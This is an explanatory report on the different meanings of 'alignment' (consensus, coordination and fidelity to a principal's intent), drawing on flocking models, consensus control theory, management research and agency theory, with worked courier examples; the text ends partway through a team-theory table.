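# The meanings of "alignment": agents agreeing, agents coordinating, and systems serving their principals

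## What are the three meanings of "alignment", and how do they differ?

"Alignment" describes how well the states, actions or aims of one party match those of another. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually means that a system does, or tries to do, what people want from it. Researchers who study flocks, conversations, companies and teams of robots have also used it to mean that the members of a group come to share a state, or that their actions fit together. Any one of these three properties can exist without the other two, so showing that a system or group has one does not show that it has another.

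The word "alignment" has become much more common in research over the past fifty years. In July 2025 the linguist Mark Liberman received a call for papers from AAAI-26, an AI conference, for a special track on matching the goals and actions of AI systems to human values. *Alignment*, his response on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives rough counts for the word in Google's research listings: about 19,000 results for 1970–1974, 1.22 million for 2010–2014 and 967,000 for 2020–2024. Counts for the everyday word "results", a check on the growth of the literature as a whole, rose only from 200,000 to 760,000 between the first two periods. The counts for "alignment" cover every sense of the word, including those unrelated to what agents do with or for one another, such as aligning gene sequences in biology, sentences across languages in translation software, and wheels on cars.

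### Agents, principals and what has to match

An *agent* here is anything that acts on a goal or a rule, with or without intentions, such as a simulated bird, a robot, an employee or an AI system. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) points out that in everyday and philosophical usage, an agent is expected to deliberate and sometimes to bear moral responsibility. Economists use the word almost as a synonym for "actor", and AI engineers apply it to a program that maps inputs to outputs.

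A *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts and whose wishes have priority. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates authority to an agent, as an employer does to an employee.

Suppose a dispatcher wants one courier to take a parcel to Mill Street and another to take one to Harbour Road. The dispatcher is the principal and the couriers are the agents. Someone who calls the couriers "aligned" could mean any of the following.

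| Property | Parties to compare | What has to match | Who has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Agent with agent | A state, such as a heading, an estimate or an answer, whatever that state is | Nobody, as a rule |
| Coordination | Each agent's actions with the other agents' actions | The actions fit together so that a joint task succeeds; they need not be the same | Nobody among the agents |
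| Intent fidelity | Agent with principal | What the agent does, or tries to do, and what the principal wants | The principal |

To see why the last column matters, suppose a courier who lives at Station Road persuades the dispatcher to want both parcels delivered there. The two now agree completely, but the courier has changed the dispatcher's wish instead of serving it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for AI that helps people and machines cooperate, distinguishes fields by whether one party's preferences take priority. In AI alignment, the human has "normative priority" over the machine. The agenda calls such problems "vertical", and calls problems with several principals whose preferences all count "horizontal". These terms also apply to alignment in general. Vertical alignment is a match between a party and one with authority over it, and horizontal alignment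 is a match between parties of equal standing, such as two couriers or two departments.

Psychologists use "alignment" in a sense that is close to consensus but also covers some coordination. Rachar (2018), in *Alignment and commitment in joint action*, describes it as the dynamic matching or coordination of people's behaviour or cognitive states over time. For instance, people in rocking chairs fall into the same rhythm, and in many such studies participants align even after the experimenters tell them to ignore each other. Rachar argues that alignment alone is not enough for joint action, using an example from the philosopher John Searle. In one scene, picnickers scattered about a park run for the same shelter when it starts to rain. In another, a dance troupe makes exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, and according to Rachar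 this is because they have a joint commitment. Coordination doesn't require one, since the picnickers coordinate to some extent merely by not running into one another.

Coordination does require someone or something to handle the ways one activity depends on another. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe it as settling who does what and in which order, and they adopt Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's 1990 definition of coordination as managing the interdependencies between activities. Malone and Crowston listed three kinds of interdependency, and a delivery round can have all of them. One courier may have to finish loading before the other can start (a prerequisite), both may need the only van (a shared resource), or a customer may want both parcels at the same moment (simultaneity).

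*Cooperation* means that agents act for joint benefit even though their interests may differ. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen distinguish it from coordination with the example of a road. Drivers need coordination to have a rule about which side to use, and cooperation to keep to that rule when crossing over would get them past slow traffic.

The couriers can have either problem alone. If both care only that the parcels arrive, their interests are identical, but if each picks an address by tossing a coin, they will go to the same one half the time. If instead Harbour Road is an hour further away and the couriers are paid by the parcel, both may know how to divide the work, but each would prefer that the other take the long trip. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines cooperation more broadly, as any mutually beneficial set of actions when the parties could have ended up with something worse.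 By that definition, even the coin-tossing couriers cooperate when they happen to pick different addresses. The narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a failure of goodwill from a failure to coordinate.

The words "does, or tries to do" complicate intent fidelity, because trying and doing can differ. A courier who misreads 14 as 41 is trying to do what the dispatcher wants but not doing it. According to *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), an analysis of direct and social goals for AI systems, people usually describe AI alignment as a match of goals, but what ultimately matters to the principal is what the agent does. An agent with good motives may fall short even without making a mistake like the courier's. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that an agent whose incentives are identical to the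 principal's can still act against the principal's wishes if one knows something the other does not. For example, the dispatcher may know that the customer has moved and forget to tell the courier.

LaCroix also asks anyone who claims alignment to state for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Even in a small delivery firm, "whom" could mean the dispatcher, the owner, the customer or a neighbour affected by where the van parks.

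### Three failed deliveries

On Monday the couriers agree that both parcels go to Station Road, so nobody goes to Mill Street or Harbour Road, where the parcels are due. If they had both settled on Mill Street instead, one parcel would still have gone undelivered, because this job requires the couriers to go to different places.

On Tuesday they work from last week's list. They divide its two addresses sensibly, give the van to whoever has the longer trip, and finish early, but both parcels are on the wrong doorsteps. They coordinated well on the task on the old list, but not on the dispatcher's task. A claim that agents coordinated well is incomplete until it names the task, and the agents' task may not be the one their principal had in mind.

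On Wednesday the dispatcher gives each courier the right address and tells both to drive straight there. Both obey, but they meet head-on in a single-lane alley and neither reverses.

An inspector who checked each courier against the instruction given would find no fault with either. One could object that a truly faithful courier would have backed out, since the dispatcher obviously wants both parcels delivered. That is fair, but it judges the couriers by the dispatcher's wish for the whole round instead of by their instructions, and meeting that wish takes knowledge of what the other courier is doing. The objection also doesn't apply if the couriers work for rival dispatchers, who have no common wish. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a mathematical study of such cases, shows that the principals can together do arbitrarily badly even when each has perfect control of its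 own agent.

Monday's couriers had only consensus, Tuesday's had only coordination, and Wednesday's had only intent fidelity, at least when each courier is considered separately. So none of the three guarantees another, and even two together don't guarantee the third. Couriers who go to the same wrong house and skilfully carry a piano into it have consensus and coordination but not intent fidelity. If both go to the right house, trying to do what the dispatcher wants, but arrive an hour apart, they have consensus and intent fidelity but not coordination, and the piano stays on the pavement. On a day when everything goes to plan, with one courier in Mill Street and the other in Harbour Road, they have coordination and intent fidelity but no consensus about where to be.

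They presumably do agree about the plan, though. Each knows who is going where, which is how two people ordinarily avoid turning up at the same door. Consensus about a plan can therefore produce coordination, even though consensus about a destination ruins it. Anyone claiming consensus, like anyone claiming coordination, needs to specify what it is about.

### A double meaning from 1976

Long before "alignment" was a common word in AI, sociologists had noticed that it had two meanings. "Aligning actions", a 1976 paper by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, examines what people say when a social situation goes wrong or threatens to. Liberman reproduced long passages from it in a second Language Log post, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*. The teaching publisher JoVE lists the main types of aligning action: disclaimers, which come before the act ("I'm not an expert, but..."); accounts,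 which excuse or justify it afterwards; and apologies.

Stokes and Hewitt thought that such talk has two functions, and they acknowledged using "alignment" in two senses. In the first, people align their individual acts with one another to create a joint act, which is close to coordination. In the second, which Stokes and Hewitt considered more important for their analysis, people deal with a perceived gap between what is happening and what their culture treats as typical, proper or desirable. In this sense, people must align their conduct with a standard, and the others present may only be an audience.

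Liberman wrote that this second sense is "exactly" what people now mean by AI alignment, "or so it seems to me". The claim has some merit, because in both usages conduct is judged against a standard that the agent did not set, and it is normally the conduct that should change to fit the standard. The resemblance is strongest for *value alignment*, the idea that an AI's objectives should match human values, which may differ from what its user asks for. The conference call that prompted Liberman to write was about human values, which are at least closely related to a culture's expectations.

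It is much weaker for intent fidelity, because a culture is not a principal. It doesn't assign tasks, and nobody can ask it to clarify an instruction. A courier who rings the bell and politely hands over the parcel has met every expectation of the trade, even if it was the wrong house. If a dishonest dispatcher wants parcels opened and resold, a courier who obeys serves the principal but violates the culture's norms.

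A second difference, which Liberman does not discuss, is that aligning actions are largely verbal repairs. A good apology can restore the fit between a late courier and what people expect of couriers. The apology then succeeds by the sociologists' standard, even though the dispatcher wanted the parcel delivered on time and it was late.

There is also no evidence that the AI usage comes from the sociological one. Liberman looked briefly through the publications of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early user of the term in AI, and found no reference to the sociological usage. The parallel is better evidence that the word naturally takes on both meanings than that one field borrowed it from the other.

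### When a shared word does harm

Most words have several related senses and cause no trouble, which LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni call innocent polysemy. For example, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* discusses the alignment of agents' payoffs in one section and the alignment of a machine with human intentions in another, and it states each time what it is comparing. A reader of Liberman's first post described a looser use. The reader had once raised a concern at work, and a manager replied, "I am totally aligned with you." The manager might have shared the worry, planned to act on it together with the employee, or intended to do whatever the employee asked. The reply was reassuring, but the employee would have had to find out which meaning was intended before relying on it.

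The different senses of "alignment" cause harm when an argument switches between them, which is called *equivocation*. For example, someone might argue that Monday's couriers are aligned (they agree on Station Road), that aligned couriers (those who do what the dispatcher wants) serve their dispatcher, and that Monday's couriers therefore serve their dispatcher. Each premise is true in its own sense of "aligned", but the conclusion is false. Replacing "aligned" with its meaning in each premise fixes the problem, because the premises no longer appear to connect.

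A *mislabelled measurement* is harder to spot, because there may be no argument to inspect. For example, the firm's software might log how often the couriers' phones show the same destination, and the monthly report might call this figure "alignment with customer needs". The report may use the word in a single sense throughout, but the label doesn't describe what the software measured. To notice this, a reader has to check which two things the software compared.

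LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that a related gap exists within AI. To the public and policymakers, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, while technical work usually measures narrow proxies, such as how well a system fits a record of people's stated preferences. They coin the word "glosslighting" for using a term's familiar meaning to impress while keeping a technical one to fall back on, and they stress that this doesn't require an intention to deceive. The mix-up in the couriers' report is simpler, because it confuses two properties that are equally easy to define, and it could happen without a public audience.

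It is sometimes reasonable to measure one property to learn about another. If the two couriers separately read the dispatcher's handwriting and both make out "14 Mill Street", their agreement is some evidence that they have read it correctly, but it is almost no evidence if one copied from the other. A proxy is reasonable rather than mislabelled when there is a reason to expect the two properties to go together in the case at hand, and someone can check that reason.

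## What did "alignment" mean in models of flocks and networked agents?

In models of flocks and networked agents, "alignment" meant that the agents reached consensus, moving in the same direction or, more generally, holding the same value of some quantity. The term spread with these models from computer animation to physics and then to control engineering. Most of the models had no principal, because nobody wanted the simulated birds to go anywhere in particular. Researchers who wanted to steer a flock had to supplement the rules that made its members agree.

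### Reynolds's boids

Craig Reynolds, who worked on computer graphics at the company Symbolics, wanted to animate flocks of birds without scripting the path of each one. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in decreasing order of priority:

1. Collision avoidance: steer away from flockmates that are too close.
2. Velocity matching: fly at the same speed and heading as nearby flockmates.
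3. Flock centring: stay near the middle of the nearby flockmates.

Each boid responds only to its neighbours, and a neighbour's influence falls with the square of its distance. The flock has no leader and no overall plan. Boids released near one another still soon become "polarized", meaning they head in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed.

Later writers call the second rule "alignment". *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016), for example, credits the 1987 paper with rules of "cohesion", "separation" and "alignment", although Reynolds gave his rules none of those names there. His paper does use "alignment" in a footnote, which explains "polarization" as a term from zoology meaning "alignment of animal groups". So Reynolds used the word for the state of a group, and later writers use it for the rule that produces that state.

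Velocity matching also helps with coordination. Boids with the same velocity keep the same distance from one another, so they are unlikely to collide soon, and Reynolds describes the rule as a predictive version of collision avoidance. But neighbours can agree without the whole flock agreeing. A flock can split when it meets an obstacle, and a boid that still has neighbours to fly with will stay with them while the rest of the flock turns away.

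Reynolds was also the boids' principal, and he spent a lot of time trying to make flocks go where he intended ("these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!"). An animator may need a flock to enter from the left 2.3 seconds into a shot, turn upward at 3.5 seconds and leave the frame by 4.0 seconds. The three rules produce only what Reynolds called "happy aimless flocking". They don't include the animator's wishes, so boids could follow all three perfectly and still fly the wrong way.

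To remedy this, he added a rule, the "migratory urge", which turns each boid towards a target direction or point. The animator moves the target along the desired path, a little ahead of the flock. The boids still match one another, but they also have information about what the animator wants.

### The Vicsek model

The physicist Tamás Vicsek and four colleagues reduced flocking to something close to velocity matching alone. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, described particles that all move at the same constant speed *v* on a square whose opposite edges join up. At each time step, every particle takes the average heading of all particles within a distance *r*, itself included, plus a random error:

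new heading = average heading within *r* + random error between −η/2 and +η/2

The number η (eta) sets the amount of noise. At η = 0 the particles copy the average exactly, and at η = 2π their headings are completely random. The physicists compared the model to a magnet, with noise corresponding to temperature. In a magnet, an interaction between neighbouring atoms tends to align their spins, while heat disturbs them.

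To measure how ordered the motion is, Vicsek and colleagues used a score called the *order parameter*, which for *N* particles is

vₐ = |**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**ₙ| / (*N* × *v*)

The score is the length of the arrow obtained by adding all the velocities as arrows, divided by the greatest length it could have. If 300 birds all fly north, the score is 1. If 150 fly north and 150 fly south, the arrows cancel and the score is 0, even though the birds within each half agree perfectly. If half fly north and half fly east, the score is about 0.71 and the average direction is north-east, although no bird is flying that way.

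The illustrative simulations used 300 particles that moved 0.03*r* per step. In a large box (side 25*r*) with little noise (η = 0.1), the particles formed groups, each moving in its own random direction. In a smaller box (side 7*r*) with more noise (η = 2.0), they moved randomly with some correlation. In the smallest box (side 5*r*), again with η = 0.1, practically all of them moved in the same "spontaneously selected direction". Vicsek and colleagues did further runs with up to 10,000 particles, at a density of 0.4 particles per square of side *r*, and estimated from them that an infinitely large system would become ordered once the noise fell below about 2.9.

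"Spontaneously" means that the shared direction arises from the random starting positions and headings and the noise. *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model* (Miranda-Filho, Sobral and colleagues, 2022) uses "alignment" for this, saying that a score above zero reflects the alignment of most agents in a spontaneously chosen direction. A second run would usually produce a different direction but the same score, since vₐ measures only the length of the total arrow.

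Suppose that an operator wants the flock to fly north. A measure of intent fidelity would have to include that wish. One simple choice is to take the cosine of the angle between each bird's heading and north, and average it over the flock. This gives

northward score = vₐ × cos(angle between the flock's average direction and north)

A flock in perfect agreement always has a vₐ of 1, but its northward score is 1 if it flies north, 0 if it flies east and −1 if it flies south. High agreement is therefore no reason to infer that the flock is doing what this operator wants. However, because a cosine is never more than 1, the northward score can't be higher than vₐ, so a flock whose members disagree can't be doing what this operator wants. Low agreement is therefore a reason to suspect failure, but only if the operator wants everyone to go the same way, whereas a dispatcher with parcels for two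 addresses wants them to go different ways.

*Absence of O(2) symmetry in the Vicsek model* (2026) reports that the model's original formulation in terms of angles does not treat all directions alike, although physicists had long assumed that it did. In simulations, shifting all the angles by the same adaptively chosen amount could suppress flocking even at low noise. The flock's direction may therefore be less free than "spontaneous" suggests, but a bias in the arithmetic still doesn't reflect anyone's wishes.

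Most of the later debate about the model has concerned how order appears as the noise falls. Vicsek and colleagues thought that vₐ rises smoothly from zero, which physicists call a continuous transition. *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007) instead reported a sudden jump at any finite density and speed, if the system is large enough. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) replied that the jump in the original model might be an artefact of the joined-up edges. *The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (2015) supported the jump and explained that it is easy to miss because it depends on the particles separating into dense and sparse regions, which cannot happen in a box smaller than a certain size.

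That is now the more common view. Yu, Li and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Interpretations of Phase Transitions in the Vicsek Model*, accept it for changes in noise, but find a continuous transition when the average distance between particles changes instead. Very slow particles may be an exception too, since *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) describes the transition as continuous in the limit of zero speed. Whether the transition is continuous affects how abruptly a flock falls into agreement, but not where it goes.

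### A proof that headings converge

Vicsek and colleagues had shown agreement in simulations, without proving that it must occur. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, supplied a proof for a simplified version. They left out the noise and treated headings as ordinary numbers, so that each agent's new heading is the plain average of its own and its neighbours':

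new heading = (own heading + sum of neighbours' headings) / (1 + number of neighbours)

Each step multiplies the list of headings by a matrix with no negative entries and rows that each add up to 1, so every new heading is a weighted average of the old ones. The difficulty is that the matrix keeps changing, because agents gain and lose neighbours as they move.

Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that the agents converge on a common heading if time can be divided into consecutive stretches of limited length and the links that occur during each stretch would together connect the whole group. The agents don't all have to be linked at any one moment. Multiplying the matrices for one stretch gives a matrix that mixes everyone's headings to some extent. As more stretches go by, the product of all the matrices approaches a matrix whose rows are identical, so every agent ends up with the same weighted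 average of the starting headings.

The title uses the word "coordination", but in this report's terms the theorem is about consensus. It shows that a common heading exists and depends only on the starting headings and on which agents were near each other at each step. It does not address whether that heading is a good one.

The simplification shows how little the theorem requires of the final direction. Liu and Barabási note that an average of numbers is fundamentally different from an average of arrows. For example, two neighbours with compass headings of 350° and 10° are both facing nearly north. Vicsek's rule averages arrows, so it turns them both to 0°, or due north. The simplified rule averages the numbers 350 and 10 to get 180, so the neighbours still agree perfectly but both face due south.

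Jadbabaie and colleagues then added a leader, an extra agent whose heading never changes. The others apply the same averaging rule and count the leader as one more neighbour whenever it is in range. If all the followers are linked to the leader over every stretch of time, directly or through one another, their headings converge to the leader's. Someone who controls the leader can therefore steer the whole group, and the followers don't need to know which agent is the leader.

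### "The alignment problem" in control theory

Agents can agree on things other than headings. Control engineers use the same mathematics for robots that have to meet at one point, processors that share out a workload and sensors that combine their readings. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) brought much of this work into one framework.

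Suppose three agents, A, B and C, start with the values 0, 3 and 9. They form a line in which A exchanges values with B, and B with C, but A and C have no direct link. In each round, every agent subtracts its own value from each neighbour's, adds up the differences and changes its value by a fixed fraction of the total. The fraction must be small enough to prevent overshooting, which here means less than a half, so one third works.

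In the first round, the link between A and B moves A up by 1 and B down by 1. The link between B and C moves B up by 2 and C down by 2. The new values are 1, 4 and 7.

Engineers write this compactly with a matrix called the *graph Laplacian*, L. Each agent has a row containing its number of neighbours in its own column, −1 in the column of each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. For this line the rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If **x** is the list of values, the rule is

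new **x** = **x** − ⅓ L**x**

With **x** = (0, 3, 9), L**x** is (−3, −3, 6), so the update gives (1, 4, 7) as before. In continuous time the rule becomes d**x**/dt = −L**x**.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues measure how far the agents are from consensus with a *disagreement function*, here half the sum of the squared differences across the links. It starts at (3² + 6²)/2 = 22.5. The table follows the three agents and also shows their average distance from 10, the value an operator happens to want.

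| Round | A | B | C | Disagreement | Average distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 22.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 1.78 | 6 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The agents settle at 4 because each link moves its two ends by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves the average unchanged. Any connected network in which every link works equally in both directions also settles at its starting average. Disagreement falls to zero, but the operator is no better off than at the start. C, which began only 1 away from the target, ends 6 away.

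More rounds or a better network would not bring the agents to the operator's target of 10. Much of the research that Olfati-Saber and colleagues review is about how quickly agents reach agreement, which depends on a property of the network called its algebraic connectivity. In a network of 1,000 agents with ten links each, rewiring some of the links at random can raise this figure more than 1,500-fold. Linking A and C would bring the three agents to 4 sooner, but it would not change the value they reach. An average of 0, 3 and 9 always lies between 0 and 9, so no rule that only takes averages could bring them to 10, and information about the operator's target has to come from outside the group.

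Olfati-Saber and colleagues call the task of reaching any common value "the alignment problem", for which "it suffices that the state of all agents asymptotically be the same" (that is, in the long run). They contrast it with the *f*-consensus problem, in which the common value must also equal a specified function *f* of the starting values, such as their average. The three agents above solve the alignment problem whatever the operator wants, and they also solve the *f*-consensus problem if *f* is the average.

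The difference appears when the averaging rule changes. If each agent adopts the plain average of its own value and its neighbours', as in the proof by Jadbabaie and colleagues, then B has more influence than A or C because it has more neighbours. Starting from 0, 3 and 9, the agents settle at 27/7, or about 3.86. They agree, so this solves the alignment problem as completely as settling at 4 would, but it is the wrong answer for someone who asked for the average, which is 4.

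*f*-consensus is closer to intent fidelity, because someone has specified what the answer should be. If A, B and C are thermometers and the operator wants their mean reading, 4 is right. But *f* depends only on the agents' initial values. Suppose the operator wants the true temperature, which is 10 degrees, and all three thermometers read too low. The correctly computed average is then still off by 6 degrees.

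An average may also be a poor compromise between good options. Reynolds had seen this within a single boid, whose rules can produce conflicting turns. A boid flying between skyscrapers on a grid of streets might do well to go north or east, but averaging the two sends it north-east, into a building. He therefore gave priority to the more urgent rule instead of averaging.

### Adding a target

The operator can bring A, B and C to 10 by adding a fourth agent, D, whose value stays fixed at 10, and linking it to C. Once the values stop changing, A, B and C each equal the average of their neighbours. A's only neighbour is B, so A equals B. B is halfway between A and C, so C has the same value. C is halfway between B and D, so all three equal D, which is 10.

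This is slower than agreeing. With the same step size, the original three agents all come within 0.1 of 4 after 10 rounds. With D attached, they all need 66 rounds to come within 0.1 of 10, because the target affects A only through B and C.

Because the agents match one another, the operator has to inform only one of them, but a mistake spreads as well as the right value does. If the operator mistypes 10 as 1, then by the same reasoning every agent ends up at 1. The final disagreement is zero whether there is no fixed agent, one fixed at the right value, or one fixed at the wrong value, so the operator cannot use the disagreement function to distinguish these cases. A score for how often several language models give the same answer would have the same limitation.

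A second fixed agent can prevent agreement. If one agent fixed at 1 sits next to A while D stays at 10, the three in between settle at 3.25, 5.5 and 7.75. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out more generally that two leaders who disagree rule out consensus, and they conclude that even alignment is, in general, a cooperative task.

They also consider a single agent that refuses to cooperate and keeps its value. If C stays at 9 in the original group of three, A and B will move to 9, so the group reaches a common value but fails to compute the average. The same equations would describe a helpful leader. Whether C is a stubborn agent or a helpful leader depends on what somebody wanted the group to do, which the equations don't represent.

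The same mathematics can produce coordination in which the agents' positions all differ. Vehicles in a formation, for example, have to keep set distances from one another. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that this is still a consensus problem if each vehicle compares the actual gap to its neighbour with the desired one. Suppose vehicles A, B and C start at 0, 3 and 9 on a road, and B should be 2 ahead of A, and C 2 ahead of B. They settle at 2, 4 and 6. They agree on where the centre of the formation should be, much as the two couriers could agree on a plan that sent them to different doors. If an operator wanted the formation centred on 10, its centre would again be 6 away.

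Liu and Barabási also describe how, when engineers combine all three of Reynolds's rules, a flock with random starting conditions and more than about 100 agents tends to break into groups that go different ways. The standard solution is a "virtual leader", a moving target that exists only in the agents' software. Agents then steer partly by the difference between their own position and velocity and those of the target. Even if only some agents have this information, the others will reach the desired velocity as long as the informed agents influence them from time to time.

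This works when the virtual leader moves at a constant velocity. If its velocity varies, the agents still come to share one velocity, but Liu and Barabási warn that this velocity may not match the leader's. The mismatch can arise because the agents respond to the leader's position and velocity but not its acceleration. When engineers also supply the acceleration, the centre of the flock converges to the leader's position and velocity.

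## What did "alignment" mean in management and economics?

In management research, "alignment" usually meant that the parts of a company, such as its strategy and its computer systems, fit together. In economics, it usually meant that an agent's interests matched the principal's. A company can lack either kind of alignment because, unlike a flock, it has people in charge whose wishes take priority. Its staff may work together smoothly towards something the owners don't want, or they may share the owners' goals and still get in one another's way.

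### Strategic alignment

Management scholars had urged companies to coordinate priorities across their levels since at least 1961, but the phrase "strategic alignment" is mostly associated with a later model of how companies should use information technology. *Strategic alignment* (Henderson and Venkatraman, 1989), a working paper at MIT's Sloan School of Management, presented an early version of the model. The best-known version appeared in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1993.

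The model's four parts are business strategy, IT strategy, the company's internal organization and its IT infrastructure. Iman and Hartono's *Strategic Alignment Impacts on Organizational Performance* reproduces a diagram of the model, in which "strategic fit" links each strategy to the internal arrangements that carry it out, and "functional integration" links the business side to the IT side. If a parcel company promises same-day delivery but its software updates the drivers' routes only overnight, the company is misaligned under this model, even if its drivers and programmers are loyal. This meaning of "alignment" is closest to coordination, although plans and systems have to fit together as well as people's actions.

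The meaning of "alignment" changed over time in information systems research. *MIS Quarterly Research Curation on Information Systems Alignment* (Benbya, Leidner and Preston, 2019, updated 2023) reviews 34 articles from one leading journal. Early researchers assumed that IT strategy should conform to business strategy, which gives the business side priority, as a principal has over an agent. Later researchers questioned this and came to think the two strategies should develop together, each adjusting to the other.

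Benbya and colleagues also describe three dimensions of alignment. The strategic dimension is how well business and IT strategies match, and the operational dimension is how well IT systems match the processes they support. The social dimension is about values, communication and shared understanding among business and IT executives, so it includes a form of consensus. A company could do well on the social dimension and badly on the operational one if its executives agreed on a system that didn't suit its processes. The journal's studies of social alignment had not tested whether it improved performance.

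*Taxonomy of organizational alignment* (Contador, Satyro and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes six concepts of strategic alignment that other writers had treated as synonyms. Because "alignment" has so many meanings, it is hard to say whether it helps companies. Benbya and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis that found alignment was positively related to performance across studies, but that strategic alignment was negatively related to it in some situations. They suggest that a company may put so much effort into planning that it neglects the work itself, or may align its strategies at the top without involving the managers below.

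### Vertical and horizontal alignment in firms

*Organizational Alignment and Performance* (Kathuria, Joshi and Porth, 2007) reviewed research on alignment in companies more generally and divided alignment into vertical and horizontal kinds. Vertical alignment links decisions from the corporation down through the business unit and a function such as manufacturing to particular choices within that function. Horizontal alignment links functions or choices at the same level, as when marketing doesn't advertise a product before the factory can make it.

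Researchers often measured vertical alignment by asking two managers to rate the same priorities from 1 to 5. Kathuria and colleagues give this example:

| Priority | General manager | Manufacturing manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Quality | 4.00 | 4.34 | 0.34 |
| Delivery | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.58 |
| Flexibility | 3.25 | 4.80 | 1.55 |

The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of ratings:

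√(0.50² + 0.34² + 0.58² + 1.55²) ≈ 1.76

The researchers then subtract this pair's misalignment, 1.76, from the largest misalignment in their sample to get an alignment score. The pair's alignment is 1.24 if the largest misalignment is 3, and 3.24 if it is 5, although the two managers agree no more in the second case than in the first.

Some studies treat the general manager's ratings as the ideal, because general managers have more say in strategy. But the formula gives the same result if you swap the two columns. It would also give a perfect score if the manufacturing manager persuaded the general manager to adopt the ratings on the right, much as the courier talked the dispatcher into Station Road. The score therefore measures consensus between the two managers, not which of them gave way or whether the factory acts on the priorities they share.

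Kathuria and colleagues conclude that ample evidence shows vertical alignment improves the performance of business units, but the studies they describe have mixed results. One, with data from 20 countries, found that firms did better when their manufacturing and business strategies matched more closely. Another, of 206 global firms, found a positive link between performance and the fit among strategy, structure and processes. However, a study of top management teams found no significant relationship between the managers' consensus and any of three measures of performance. Kathuria and colleagues' own 2003 study found no direct link between performance and agreement on manufacturing priorities, though agreement did matter under some conditions, especially when the managers were relatively new to the organization.

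The review does not discuss what seems to be a pattern in these studies. Several that found no direct effect measured agreement between managers, while many that found a positive effect compared strategies, structures or practices. We would expect this if companies benefit from having parts that fit together and agreement is only one way to achieve that fit. There are exceptions, such as an Indonesian study that found a positive relationship between performance and agreement between general and manufacturing managers.

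Researchers had studied horizontal alignment much less. Most studies compared only two functions at a time, such as marketing and operations, so they could miss conflicts that appear only when a third function is involved. One study of American banks found that the fit between operations and marketing mattered more to performance than the choice of competitive strategy alone. For alignment across a whole company, Kathuria and colleagues rely mainly on the example of Southwest Airlines, which combined low fares with a single type of aircraft and early online ticket sales. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal.

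Some strategists also warn against too much fit of either kind. A company whose parts depend tightly on one another may struggle to change any of them when its market changes. Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad recommended a deliberate "misfit" between where a company is and where it wants to be.

### An agent with interests of its own

Economists have separate theories for the two ways a company can fail. *Agency theory* studies an agent whose interests differ from the principal's, and research on AI value alignment later drew on it. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied it to company managers. An owner-manager who holds all the shares pays the full price of a lavish office. One who has sold 60% of the shares pays only 40p of each pound, and the other shareholders pay the rest, so the office becomes more tempting.

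A contract can reduce such a conflict. Suppose a parcel is worth £200 to a delivery firm if it arrives. It arrives 90% of the time if the courier takes care and 50% of the time otherwise, but taking care takes effort, which the courier counts as a £20 loss. Care is worthwhile overall, since it adds £80 to the expected value of the delivery. But the dispatcher can see only whether the parcel arrives, not whether the courier was careful.

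On a flat wage, a courier who thinks only of pay and effort will be careless. A bonus of *b* pounds for each arrival changes this if

0.9*b* − 20 > 0.5*b*

which means that *b* must be more than £50. Suppose the firm offers £60. A careful courier then expects £54 in bonuses, or £34 after the cost of effort, while a careless one expects £30. If the courier could earn the equivalent of £60 elsewhere, the firm must add a basic wage of £26. It expects to make £180 − £54 − £26 = £100. With a flat wage of £60 and a careless courier, it would have expected £100 − £60 = £40.

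This arithmetic leaves out the courier's risk. Even a careful courier loses the bonus one time in ten through bad luck, and someone who dislikes risk would want higher pay in return. Bengt Holmström analysed this trade-off in 1979 and showed that any signal can improve a contract if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what the outcome provides. A record of traffic jams, for instance, would help the dispatcher distinguish bad luck from carelessness.

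A bonus for arrivals also gives the courier no reason to drive safely, even if the dispatcher wants that, and may encourage speeding. "Aligned incentives" are therefore a means to intent fidelity, and they work only as well as the reward captures what the principal wants.

### A team with one interest

*Team theory*, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book, assumes no conflict of interest. The members of a team all want the same outcome, but each must act on different information.

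Suppose that a sales manager and a workshop manager both want only to maximize their firm's profit. The sales manager knows whether a customer will pay £100 or £40 for a job. The workshop manager knows whether the work will cost £20 or £80. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Customer pays | Work costs | Profit if the firm takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £20 | £80 |
| £100 | £80 | £20 |
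| £40 | £20 | £20 |
| £40 | £80 | −£40 |

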